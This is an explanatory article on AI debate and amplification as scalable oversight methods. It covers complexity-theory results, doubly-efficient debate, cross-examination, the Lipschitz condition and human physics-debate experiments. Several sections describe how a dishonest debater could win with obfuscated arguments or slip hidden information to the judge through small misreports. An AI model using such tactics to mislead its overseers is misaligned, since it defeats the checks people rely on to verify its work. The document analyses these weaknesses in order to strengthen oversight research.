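# Can debate and amplification verify every step of a long AI justification?

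## What do debate and amplification check in a long AI justification?

AI debate and amplification are methods of scalable oversight, which aims to give AI systems accurate feedback on work too hard for a person to judge directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue over an answer while a human judge with limited time decides who wins. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed that a person answer a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for AI assistants, and that a model then learn to imitate the result. Both methods assume that a long justification breaks into steps small enough for a person to check and that AI systems can do most of the checking.

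*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and asks a language model to review the literature. The plan is to search for studies of caffeine and learning, drop any with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks. The next steps are to pool the results with a random effects model, a statistical method that allows the true effect to differ between studies, and then look for the sources of those differences.

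A computer can do some of this mechanically, but whether a flaw is "clear" is a human judgement, and the model can only predict what a human expert would say. Suppose the search finds 2,000 studies and each raises ten such questions (was the control group comparable? did too many students drop out?). The finished review then rests on 20,000 predicted judgements that no person has made. Having human raters go through them all would be prohibitively expensive, and in training it would provide feedback on only one example.

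Under amplification, a person facing the caffeine question would write down subquestions, give each one to a copy of the current model, and combine the answers. The model trains on these combined answers, so later rounds start with better assistants. If all goes well, Christiano and colleagues expect the final model to approximate an exponentially large team of copies of the person. They also point out that training discards the decomposition, and that the model may end up solving the problem in a quite different way. Any checking therefore happens during training, and someone who later asks the model about caffeine gets an answer without a list of checked steps.

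In debate, two opponents split the justification into smaller claims. They are usually called Alice, who defends the answer, and Bob, who attacks it. Bob might dispute the claim that trial 212 has no clear flaw. Alice supports that claim with narrower ones, Bob picks the one that looks false, and they repeat this until they disagree about something the judge can settle in a minute, perhaps whether a table lists eleven dropouts or one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a similar example from programming. A dispute over a large code change narrows to one function, then to one library call, then to which version of the library is running, and the judge never reads the rest of the code.

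The two methods differ most in who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each one with no side to defend, while in debate the answers come from a debater trained to win a zero-sum game against another debater. Irving and colleagues' method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical claim that may hold in one setting and fail in another.

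### The justification as a tree

The justification can be drawn as a tree with the answer at the top. Below the answer are q claims that jointly support it, below each of those are another q, and so on for d rounds of splitting, so q is the width of the tree and d is its depth. The claims at the bottom, called leaves, are small enough that a person can settle each one by answering a single question. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) define the tree formally in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Their definition also includes a rule, fixed in advance, for working out whether a claim is true from the truth of the claims below it. The choice of rule, such as "true if all of them are true" or "true if most of them are true", matters a good deal.

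Such a tree has q^d leaves. With width 10 and depth 6 that makes 10^6, or a million smallest steps. At a minute a leaf, one person would need about 16,700 hours to read them all, roughly eight working years. A single path from top to bottom passes through only six levels. Alice puts ten claims on the table at each level, so the whole debate brings sixty claims into view and the judge rules on one. A seventh level would raise the number of leaves to ten million and lengthen the path by one step. (Real arguments are less regular. At width 10, the caffeine review with its 20,000 judgements would fall somewhere between depth four and depth five.)

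Debate is attractive because it takes only six steps to reach any one of a million leaves, but that is also a reason for caution. If exactly one leaf is false and every claim needs all ten of the claims below it, each level contains exactly one false claim. To reach the false leaf, Bob has to pick the false claim out of ten, six times in a row. If he guesses, he has a one in a million chance of succeeding. The path is evidence about the tree only to the extent that whoever chooses it can identify the false claims.

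### What "certifying each step" can mean

Under the strictest definition, a method certifies each step when somebody inspects every leaf. Some documents seem to need this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts with laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage has to be right. Inspecting every leaf requires no trust in any AI, but it takes q^d human answers, which both methods are designed to avoid. According to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), the checking procedure one would like to run is typically a tree with human answers at its leaves, and it is too large to run in full, so a protocol has to skip steps.

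On a weaker reading, nobody looks at most of the leaves, but an opponent could have attacked any of them, and each would have survived. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have something like this in mind for AI systems in everyday use, where people trust one model's output as long as its opponent points out no flaw. This gives some support to every leaf, but the support is conditional. For example, Bob's silence about trial 212 is evidence that the trial is sound only if Bob would have noticed a flaw and had a reason to mention it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, say that debate needs two systems with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which is truthful. Even two able debaters may not be enough, because a dishonest one can sometimes build an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument whose few wrong steps neither side can locate with feasible computation.

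The remaining reading is statistical. Somebody draws leaves at random, finds them all correct and infers that the conclusion is probably right. Chen and colleagues call this spot-checking. If one per cent of the million leaves are false, a random sample of 300 will contain at least one false leaf with probability 1 − 0.99^300, about 95 per cent. If only one leaf is false, the probability is 0.03 per cent. A clean sample is therefore good evidence for a conclusion if overturning it would take a large number of errors, but almost no evidence if a single error could overturn it.

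Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume that, where human judgement is involved, a conclusion won't flip when a few of the human answers change. People make mistakes anyway, so a result that did flip would not mean much. That assumption seems right for the caffeine review but wrong for a contract in which one comma can change who owes money. Even where sampling works, it certifies only the conclusion, not the steps. A tree can have a true answer at the top and no errors in a sample of 300, yet still contain several thousand false leaves that nobody has found.

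### Oracles, completeness and soundness

To prove results about these methods, theorists represent the person who answers the small questions as an oracle, a function that takes a question and returns yes or no in one step. Each question is a query, and the number of queries the judge makes measures how much human time a method uses. The debaters can also query the oracle, but those queries aren't counted because they represent a model predicting what a person would say. The oracle is a black box, so the judge and debaters can learn about it only by asking it questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) represents both human judgement and an outside database this way.

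A debate method should be both complete and sound. It is complete if a debater who honestly defends a true answer can win, whatever the opponent does. It is sound if a debater who defends a false answer loses often enough for the judge to catch it, whatever that debater tries. Either guarantee is trivial to get alone, since a judge could accept every caffeine review to get completeness or reject every one to get soundness.

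The judge can be right "often enough" without being highly reliable on a single run. Under a common convention, the judge must accept true answers with probability above two thirds and false ones with probability below one third. A majority vote over many independent runs widens any fixed gap between these probabilities. With 101 runs, for example, a one-third chance of error drops well below one per cent.

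### The complexity classes

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length n of the question, such as n^2 or n^3. For n = 100, n^3 is a million, while 2^n, which is not polynomial, is about 10^30. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough test of whether a computation is feasible. They sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources needed to solve or check them. Each class in this table contains the ones above it.

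| Class | Which problems belong to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm can solve them in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Does this number have a factor between 2 and k? (The proof is the factor.) |
| MA | As for NP, but the checker may toss coins and err up to a third of the time | With a human oracle: is there a review plan that raters whose answers vary would usually pass? |
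| PSPACE | An algorithm can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win in Go with a limited number of turns? |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check | Does a network too big to write out, which a short program describes, have a route visiting every point once? |

With a human oracle added, the smaller classes fit the caffeine review fairly well. When the researcher supplies the plan, carrying it out is a P problem, because the model follows the instructions and queries the oracle wherever they call for judgement. When the researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and the model must devise a plan and defend it, the problem is in NP, with the plan and its defence as the proof. If the oracle can answer the same question differently each time, as people do,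 that NP problem becomes an MA problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras regard NP and MA problems as arguably the most important for safety, because they cover an AI that proposes a plan and then argues at length that it will work. The two large classes, PSPACE and NEXP, are included because debate between ideal players can solve problems in PSPACE, and in NEXP if the rules allow cross-examination, which lets one debater question the other's claimed steps.

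### Why the theorems are evidence only by analogy

Irving and colleagues write that their complexity arguments "are analogies only". They model the human as a polynomial-time algorithm, give the debaters unlimited computing power, and work out the most that supervision could achieve in principle. They find that, in theory, the supervisor's limits need not limit the AI.

These complexity results are hard to apply to a caffeine review, because a complexity class describes how the computation needed grows as questions get longer without limit, and the review is one question of one size. Even polynomial growth can be impractical. Brown-Cohen and Irving note that the version of an argument that people can check may be polynomially longer than the version the AI uses. If the AI needs a million steps and the human version is the square of that, nobody will write out the resulting trillion steps.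 Some theorems also rely on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. Guan and colleagues avoid such assumptions and doubt that it is prudent to rely on them now that AI is bringing them under closer scrutiny. Their examples include recent AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponential time.

Unlike an oracle, a human judge can be biased. OpenAI (2018), in its announcement *AI safety via debate*, conceded that humans might judge badly even after the debaters have reduced a dispute to its simplest facts, and that training is not guaranteed to produce optimal play. The theorems assume players who follow the right strategy, but developers have to train such players. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sets out how a developer might argue from debate to the safety of an actual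 system, and it treats these two problems separately. The developer has to defend the claim that training came close to an equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could gain much by changing strategy. The argument also assumes that human answers reward correct claims reliably enough.

Brown-Cohen and Irving say the theorems offer rigorous evidence for choosing one training setup over another, and clear limits on how things can go wrong. They hope debate protocols will eventually play a role in AI training similar to the one cryptographic protocols play in secure computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also wants formal guarantees alongside experiments. However, its research agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, rates every current debate protocol as insufficient in some way.

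Proofs that a protocol fails probably carry over to practice better than proofs that it succeeds. If a liar can beat an ideal opponent in front of an ideal judge, half-trained debaters and tired reviewers are unlikely to do better. But impossibility proofs in this field usually cover every kind of black box, so they may not apply to human judgement, which has its own structure. Li and colleagues proved a limit on what any protocol of their type can achieve, and they take it as a reason to stop modelling human judgement as a black box.

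## What could a limited judge verify if the debaters had unlimited computing power?

Suppose Alice and Bob can each carry out any computation, however long, and always choose the statement that gives them the best chance of winning. The judge is a polynomial-time algorithm that reads the finished debate and names a winner. Irving and colleagues proved that such a judge can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with limited memory and unlimited time. Without the debaters, the same judge could answer only questions in P.

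The judge can verify answers to more problems when the debaters can make more statements. If only Alice speaks, and she speaks once, debate covers NP, because her statement can be a proof that the judge checks. If Bob can then reply once, the answer is "yes" when Alice has a statement that Bob can't rebut, which is a condition of the form "there exists x such that for all y". Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all", and most theorists believe that each addition lets debate cover more problems. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE.

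### A debate over a formula

Goldberg (2022), in *Computational Complexity*, describes a Formula Game in which two players take turns giving values to the variables of a logical formula. Here Alice wants the formula to come out true and Bob wants it to come out false. They might debate this claim, where every variable is either 0 (false) or 1 (true):

*There exists x such that for all y there exists z such that (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).*

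The last two brackets together require z to differ from y. Alice opens with x = 1, which makes the first bracket true. Bob picks y = 0 and Alice answers z = 1. The judge can now see that (1 or 0) and (0 or 1) and (1 or 0), which has no unknowns, is true. If Bob had picked y = 1, Alice would have answered z = 0 and still won. But she can lose by opening with x = 0, because Bob can then reply y = 0 and make the first bracket false.

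If only the order changes, so that the claim begins "there exist x and z such that for all y", Alice has to name z before Bob names y. Bob can then give y the same value as z, which makes one of the last two brackets false. The claim is now false, and Bob wins if he plays well, even though the judge checks the same three brackets as before.

The argument works for formulas of any length. If the claim is true, Alice can always choose values that keep it true, whatever Bob chooses. If it is false, Bob can keep it false whatever Alice chooses. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible last lines, about 10^30, but the debate takes only 100 moves and the judge checks one line.

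Any problem in PSPACE can be translated in polynomial time into a formula of this kind, so a judge who can referee the game can referee all of PSPACE. Debate in this form can't decide problems outside PSPACE because, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in a footnote to *Writeup* (2020), a computer could find the winner by trying every possible debate in turn and backtracking, storing only the current one. That might take 10^30 steps but only enough memory for 100 moves. Debate with a polynomial-time judge and optimal play therefore decides exactly the problems in PSPACE.

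Counting primes, an example from Irving and colleagues, looks more like a real dispute. There are 78,498 primes up to a million. Suppose Alice says 78,499, and Bob makes her split the count in two. She might give 41,538 primes up to 500,000, which is correct, and 36,961 above it, which is one too many. She could put the extra prime in the lower half instead, but it has to go in one of them or her two numbers won't add up to her total. Bob points to the half with the error, and she splits that one. After about twenty splits, they disagree over whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check the addition at each split and test whether that number is prime.

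The same halving settles disputes about a long simulation. Alice says what state the simulation is in at the midpoint, and Bob chooses which half to challenge. Irving and colleagues warn that this works only if the simulation is deterministic. If each step involves chance, Alice can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the end result is extremely improbable.

### Alternating machines and competing provers

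The mathematics behind the PSPACE result is much older than AI debate. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied the alternating Turing machine, an imaginary computer that can split into several copies of itself. At an "existential" branch, the machine accepts if at least one copy accepts, and at a "universal" branch, only if all of them do. They proved that such a machine can do in polynomial time exactly what an ordinary computer can do in polynomial memory, and they noted the connection with winning strategies in games. In a debate, Alice's moves correspond to existential branches and Bob's to universal ones. Unlike the machine, which runs every branch, a debate follows only one and depends on the players to choose it well.

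Theorists were also studying rival debaters, which they call provers, long before anyone proposed training them. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit the model to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz. In this model, an efficient judge exchanges private messages with two provers of unlimited computing power, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no". Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that the judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE with one round of messages, and exactly those in EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time, with polynomially many rounds.

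The judge can verify more in these games because it can ask Alice a question without Bob learning what it was. If the judge's coin tosses are public, the same games can decide only problems in PSPACE, according to *Class Description*, an online catalogue of complexity classes. Kol and Raz had in mind a customer who sends a computation to two competing cloud companies and can trust the result as long as one of them is reliable. Their protocols and Feige and Kilian's rely on turning the problem into algebra, which works better for a known circuit than for human judgement.

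### How cross-examination reaches NEXP

Halving a simulation works only if the judge can read its state at the midpoint. When the state is too big for that, Alice can give only a loose description, which she can exploit. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in debates between people about physics puzzles. In one puzzle, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but an increase would cause a spill only if it means the ice and the air together. The debater could switch meanings depending on which half of the argument the opponent attacked.

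Their remedy was cross-examination. Bob may question a copy of Alice saved when she made her claim. The copy doesn't know which half Bob will attack, so it can't tailor its answer. If it says "only the ice", Bob attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If several copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

This rule lets Alice, in effect, commit to a document far too long for anyone to write out. One NEXP problem is whether an enormous network that a short program describes has a route that visits every point once. Suppose Alice says that it does. Bob can ask one copy of her which point comes at step 5,000,000 and another copy which point comes next, and the judge can run the program to check whether the two are connected. If the route visits a point twice, Bob can show this by asking about the two steps where it appears. Any false route has one of these faults,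 and two short answers are enough to show it. Barnes and colleagues proved that debate with cross-examination can settle every problem in NEXP.

People can't be copied as language models easily can, so the human experiments had to approximate saved copies, for example by letting a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate answer the question. The rule also rewards a debater for being unpredictable to the opponent while still agreeing with its own copies, and Barnes and colleagues think the resulting game has no equilibrium. If so, it is unclear what training would converge to, regardless of which problems ideal players could solve.

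### How much of the debate must the judge read?

The PSPACE theorem lets the judge read the entire debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little would do. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to decide correctly whenever the honest side plays well. Bits of the input and bits of the debate both count. Alice and Bob can write as much as they like for free. (A query here means reading one bit. It is not a question to the human-judgement oracle.)

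Suppose a circuit of s two-input logic gates computes the function, and everybody knows how the circuit is wired. Alice says the output is 0 and Bob says it is 1. The debate then goes as follows.

1. Alice writes down a value for every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob names one gate.
3. The judge reads the name, which takes log s bits (with logarithms to base 2), and then looks up what Alice wrote for that gate and for its two inputs, which takes three more.
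4. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if he named the output gate and Alice wrote 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the output really is 0, Alice writes down the correct values and Bob can find no error. If it is 1, Alice either admits this at the output gate or writes a false value somewhere. If she has lied, Bob works through the gates from the inputs upwards until he finds the first false value. That gate's inputs are right and its output is wrong, so he names it and wins. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits. With 2^30 gates, about a billion, that is 33 bits, 30 to identify the gate and 3 to check it. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit.

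Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a debate in which the players start at the circuit's output and work down, taking turns to choose an input, much as in the Formula Game. This requires one bit per level, plus one to read the input at the bottom. That is fine for shallow circuits, but a circuit with a million gates and 1,000 levels would need 1,001 bits, compared with 23 if Bob names a gate directly.

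The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit is 0 or 1, so after reading one, the judge has at most two places to look next. A judge who reads k bits can therefore consult fewer than 2^k different places across all possible debates. An input bit that the judge would never consult can't affect who wins a well-played debate, so if the right answer depends on all n input bits, 2^k must exceed n, and k must exceed log n. For an input of a million bits, the minimum is 20. A judge who tosses coins and may err a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3 bits.

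Their main result is that the functions a judge can decide with O(log n) queries, meaning at most some fixed multiple of log n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that can depend only on the length of the question. To prove one direction, they start with any PSPACE debate, where the judge's checking is a circuit of polynomial size. Alice can write out the gates of that circuit and Bob can name a faulty one, so the judge only has to check that gate. For the other direction, if the judge reads only O(log n) bits, there are only polynomially many places the judge could look. The debate can then be shortened to polynomial length, and the judge's procedure fits in a lookup table, which serves as the hint.

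According to the paper's conclusion, the judge needs "only around 20 queries" for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. This understates the number, since 20 is the lower bound. If the judge's own checking needs n^2 gates, the formula gives 43 bits, and with n^3 gates it gives 63. Both numbers are still tiny, and it would be hard to show that any particular problem needs many more. Proving that some problem in NP needs log n + 6 bits would also prove that it needs a circuit of at least 8n gates, and the best bound of that kind cited in the paper was about 5n.

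### What it costs to find the flaw

In all of these results, Bob knows where to attack whenever Alice's argument is false. He knows which half of the range has the extra prime, or which gate in a billion is wrong. The theorems assume he has unlimited computing power, so they count only the judge's work and not the work Bob does to find the error.

Bob can recompute the circuit's billion gates in seconds. In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras built protocols for debaters with limited computing power around cases like this, where the honest side can redo the computation. Counting the primes up to 2^200 is much harder for Bob. The judge needs about 200 rounds of addition and one primality test, but Bob needs the exact count in each half of the range, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take him roughly 2^100 steps.

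Hubinger (2020) states in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* that reaching a class in this sense means only that the answer is correct if the model is optimal, not that a person could verify it. A commenter replied that nobody can build a machine that plays optimally on problems outside P, so safety arguments about optimal play don't establish anything about the machines people will build. Another answered that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful, just as a learning algorithm is more trustworthy if it provably converges under ideal conditions. That seems fair, but a result about optimal play gives little reason to trust a particular verdict.

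Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real debaters would make up for limited computing power with clever internal representations, which would let them find flaws in arguments too long to write out. In *Debate update* (2020) they call that hope "overly optimistic". They write that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, where the whole proof is short enough for a debater to go through. For longer arguments, when Bob fails to name a wrong step, the judge can't tell whether the argument is sound or Bob lacked the computing power to find the mistake.

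## Can every step be certified when the whole justification is written out?

Bob can always find a mistake if the justification is short enough for him to redo in full. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit debate to justifications of this kind. They treat a justification as the record of a program that runs for T steps. For the caffeine review, the program is the researcher's plan, and at each step the model looks something up, calculates something or predicts what a rater would say. In the simplest version, the raters always give the same answer to the same question.

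A debate is doubly efficient if the honest AI and the judge both need to do only limited work. The honest AI may use at most some fixed multiple of T log T steps of computation, which is little more than the T steps the program itself takes. The log T factor covers keeping track of its place in the record, which takes about 20 bits for a million steps. The judge should need only a few human answers, ideally a number that doesn't grow with T. To make precise the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying, Brown-Cohen and colleagues want the honest AI to win even against a dishonest AI with unlimited computing power.

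### Halving the record

The first protocol is the halving method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei used for long simulations. Suppose Alice claims that a program answers "yes" after 1,000,000 steps, and Bob disagrees. Alice states the contents of the program's memory at step 500,000, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this until one step is left. The judge then checks that every state Alice gave is a possible state of the program, and that the remaining step leads from the state before it to the state after it, which takes at most one question to a person. Since 2^20 is slightly more than a million, the debate lasts 20 rounds and the judge looks at about 20 states.

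If the answer really is "yes", Alice runs the program once and reports the true states, which pass every check whichever halves Bob picks, so the protocol is complete. If the answer is "no", the disputed stretch starts from a true state and ends in a false one. Bob picks the second half when Alice's halfway state is true and the first half when it is false, so each new stretch also starts true and ends false. The last stretch is a single step from a true state to a false one, which the judge rejects, so the protocol is sound. To choose correctly, Bob has to rerun parts of the program, about two million steps in total.

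Bob can manage that, but the size of the states is a problem. Late in the caffeine review, the program's memory might hold half a page of notes on each of 2,000 studies, so the judge would have to look through a thousand pages for every such state.

### Naming one step

Cross-examination removes this burden. As in the circuit debate, Alice writes out everything, here all T steps. Bob names one he thinks is wrong and lists the earlier steps it depends on. The judge reads only those steps and checks the one Bob named, asking a person at most one question. With a million steps, the judge now checks one step instead of about 20 states.

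The proof is the same as for the circuit. If Alice is honest, her record has no wrong step for Bob to name. If she lies, Bob runs the program, compares his record with hers, and names the first step where they differ. Alice's version of that step is wrong, although everything it depends on is right.

The circuit result measured the number of bits a judge reads, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open how questions to people would add to that total. The 2023 protocol limits the number of human judgements needed. For example, a caffeine review with 20,000 predicted judgements requires one human judgement per debate.

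A person has then checked one step and Bob has checked the rest, so how much this certifies depends on Bob. Chen and colleagues list equal ability as a requirement for debate, but in this protocol an honest Bob needs only enough computing power to run the program, however much Alice has. However, the proof assumes that he predicts the raters perfectly.

Suppose the debaters' predictions are right 99 per cent of the time, and Alice has hidden one false judgement among the 20,000. Bob will disagree with her in about 200 places where she is right, and he can challenge only one step. If they all look equally wrong to him, his chance of picking the false one is about 1 in 200. An honest Alice can also lose if she mispredicts a single judgement, because an opponent who notices can win on that step even if it makes no difference to the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their model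 may overestimate AI systems' ability to make these predictions, and they leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

### When Alice has to find the plan herself

So far the researcher has supplied the plan. If Alice has to devise it herself, which makes this an NP problem, she first writes out the plan and its justification, together called a witness. The program that she and Bob debate now checks that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then executes the plan.

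Both proofs carry over. If a good witness exists and Alice has it, she wins. If none exists, any witness she offers has a fault, and Bob can find it by running the checks, without having to prove that no better plan exists.

The theorem's count of the honest side's work excludes finding the witness, which may be far harder than checking it. If Alice can't think of a good plan, she loses the debate even when her claim is true. Bob's victory therefore shows only that her case for caffeine fails, not that caffeine doesn't work.

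### Raters who disagree

Real raters won't all agree about whether trial 212 has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this disagreement by asking a randomly chosen rater, so each question has some probability of a "yes". Since no single answer is correct, Alice reports a probability at each step, such as a 75 per cent chance that a rater would find a flaw.

The program still needs an actual yes or no, because later steps depend on the answer. If Alice drew it herself, she could pick whichever answer suited her and claim it was random, so the two debaters draw it together.

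1. Alice gets a number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a separate copy of Alice. (With language models, a copy can be the same model with the earlier messages removed.)
2. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.60 and 0.83 give 0.43.
3. The answer is "yes" if the result is no greater than Alice's probability. Here 0.43 is below 0.75, so the program continues as if a rater had found a flaw.

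If one of the numbers is uniformly random and the other doesn't depend on it, the result is uniformly random too. So either debater can keep the draw fair without trusting the other.

Bob can stop the debate at any step by disputing Alice's probability. The judge then puts that one question to many raters and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's probability. Bob wins if the two differ by too much, and otherwise Alice wins. If Bob never objects, the last answer drawn is the verdict. The judge accepts true claims with probability at least 3/5 and false ones with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate can widen this gap.

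Small misreports still go unpunished, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater could use them to pass hidden information to the judge. The theorem also treats the raters' average as the truth. If three quarters of them see a flaw that isn't there, the correct report for Alice under the theorem is 75 per cent. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

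### The Lipschitz condition

Nobody can estimate these probabilities exactly, and small errors can accumulate. Over T steps, an error of about 1/T at each one may be enough to change the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the program to be K-Lipschitz. Let O be the real raters and O′ any other set of raters. The condition is

|P(program outputs "yes" with O) − P(program outputs "yes" with O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any question).

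If the probability of a "yes" changes by at most one percentage point for each question, the probability of the final "yes" changes by less than K points.

Their example is a survey of yes-or-no answers. A program that picks one person at random and reports the answer has a K of about 1, because the average answer barely changes when every probability shifts slightly. A program that reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd has a much larger K. If 1,000 people are all certain to answer "no", the number of "yes" answers is zero, which is even. If each person instead has a 0.1 per cent chance of answering "yes", the number is odd about 43 per cent of the time. Changing each person's probability by 0.001 therefore changes the probability of an odd result by about 0.43, so K has to be above 430.

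Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that a result means little anyway if tiny errors can overturn it. Chen and colleagues later defended spot-checking in the same way. Li and colleagues likewise think we should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgements but depends heavily on individual ones. This reasoning is convincing for a survey.

But the condition also excludes legal contracts. Suppose raters are certain to approve each of a contract's 1,000 clauses. If the probability of approval falls to 99.9 per cent per clause, the chance that all 1,000 pass drops from 100 per cent to 37 per cent, so K is above 630. The theorem reduces the judge's work only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T. When every clause must pass, K grows about as fast as the number of clauses, so the noisy protocol gives almost no help with the contract, even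 though the simple protocol, with raters who always agree, handles it easily.

### How large is the constant?

When Bob objects, the judge needs r = 192 × d² × ln 100 answers, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1, d is 150 and d² is 22,500, so

r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The number of answers is constant in the sense that it doesn't depend on T. But the judge needs 19.9 million answers to the same question, such as whether trial 212 has a clear flaw. At a minute each, they would take about 160 working years. The judge needs so many because Alice loses if her figure of 75 per cent is off by more than 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. The number also grows with the square of K, so K = 10 would require about two billion answers.

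For a program of a million steps, skipping the debate would take less human effort. The judge could run the program directly and ask a real rater whenever a step requires a judgement. That takes at most a million answers and gives the right result more than two thirds of the time, which is better than the three fifths the debate guarantees. With these constants, the protocol saves human effort only when a justification contains more than about 20 million judgements, and the caffeine review contains 20,000.

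Brown-Cohen and colleagues didn't try to make the constants small. Their proof appears to work with d = 10 for K = 1, which reduces r to about 88,000, still more than four times the number of judgements in the whole review. The honest side's guaranteed chance of winning is then barely better than even. The result is best read as showing that the number of human answers can stay fixed as justifications grow. It doesn't give a practical number of answers for any particular justification.

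The proof is in little doubt. Its authors also wrote a version in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The notes, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, explain that the Lean version covers the protocol's correctness and the number of queries but not memory use. It uses an outside source of randomness in place of the joint draw, and its constants differ from the paper's. In the online discussion *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". The computer check establishes that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not whether a real review plan has a small K.

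### The cost of writing everything out

In all these protocols, the honest AI has to produce the entire justification in a form that people could check. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice. A coding model, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In an ordinary debate, it would explain only the parts its opponent attacked.

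The promise that honesty takes little more computation than solving the problem applies to the full written-out justification. T is the number of steps in that justification, which people can check, and the AI may have found its answer in far fewer. Suppose a model can recognise in about a thousand steps that trial 212's data are fabricated, because it learned the signs from two million papers in its training data. If the only justification people could check went through those papers, with ten judgements on each, T would be 20 million. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* regards "I learnt this from many relevant examples in the training data" as a central kind of argument. If that is right, cases like this may be common.

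A stronger objection is that some AI reasoning has no human-readable form at all. Brown-Cohen and Irving reply with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slow-down. Human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, so the human version should be at most polynomially longer than the AI's. They admit that this can still be too long to be practical. If the polynomial were n^100, a ten-step argument would become one of 10^100 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

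Even where the polynomial is small, the reply may provide a record of steps that doesn't justify the AI's conclusion. A person can check any single multiplication inside a neural network, so a complete list of the network's arithmetic is, in a sense, a justification made of checkable steps. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is roughly 200 billion operations for each word or part of a word it writes. Checking them all would establish only that the network outputs "fabricated" when given trial 212. To establish that the data are fabricated, the steps have to be reasons that people would accept, and the Church–Turing thesis doesn't guarantee that a short list of such reasons exists.

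Brown-Cohen and Irving considered saving work by keeping the AI's short argument and writing out in full only the step that Bob disputes. They found that Alice can defeat this method by offering steps that neither she nor Bob can evaluate.

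## Why can a debater who knows an argument is wrong fail to find the wrong step?

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues ran into steps that neither side could evaluate in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes, who was playing both debaters, was confident that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply a higher pressure in one pipe, and therefore a longer jet. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't identify the mistake.

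Her reason for rejecting the conclusion had nothing to do with the steps of the Bernoulli argument, so it didn't help her choose which step to attack. Obfuscated arguments are hard to refute because a debater can know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is wrong.

### The debates about physics

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but a careful grasp of the concepts. The debaters were researchers and contractors who knew more physics than the judges. The first judges were online workers, who tended to rush. Barnes and Christiano later accepted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, which gave them attentive judges who were unlikely to solve the puzzles alone. They wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time after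 at most ten minutes of reading.

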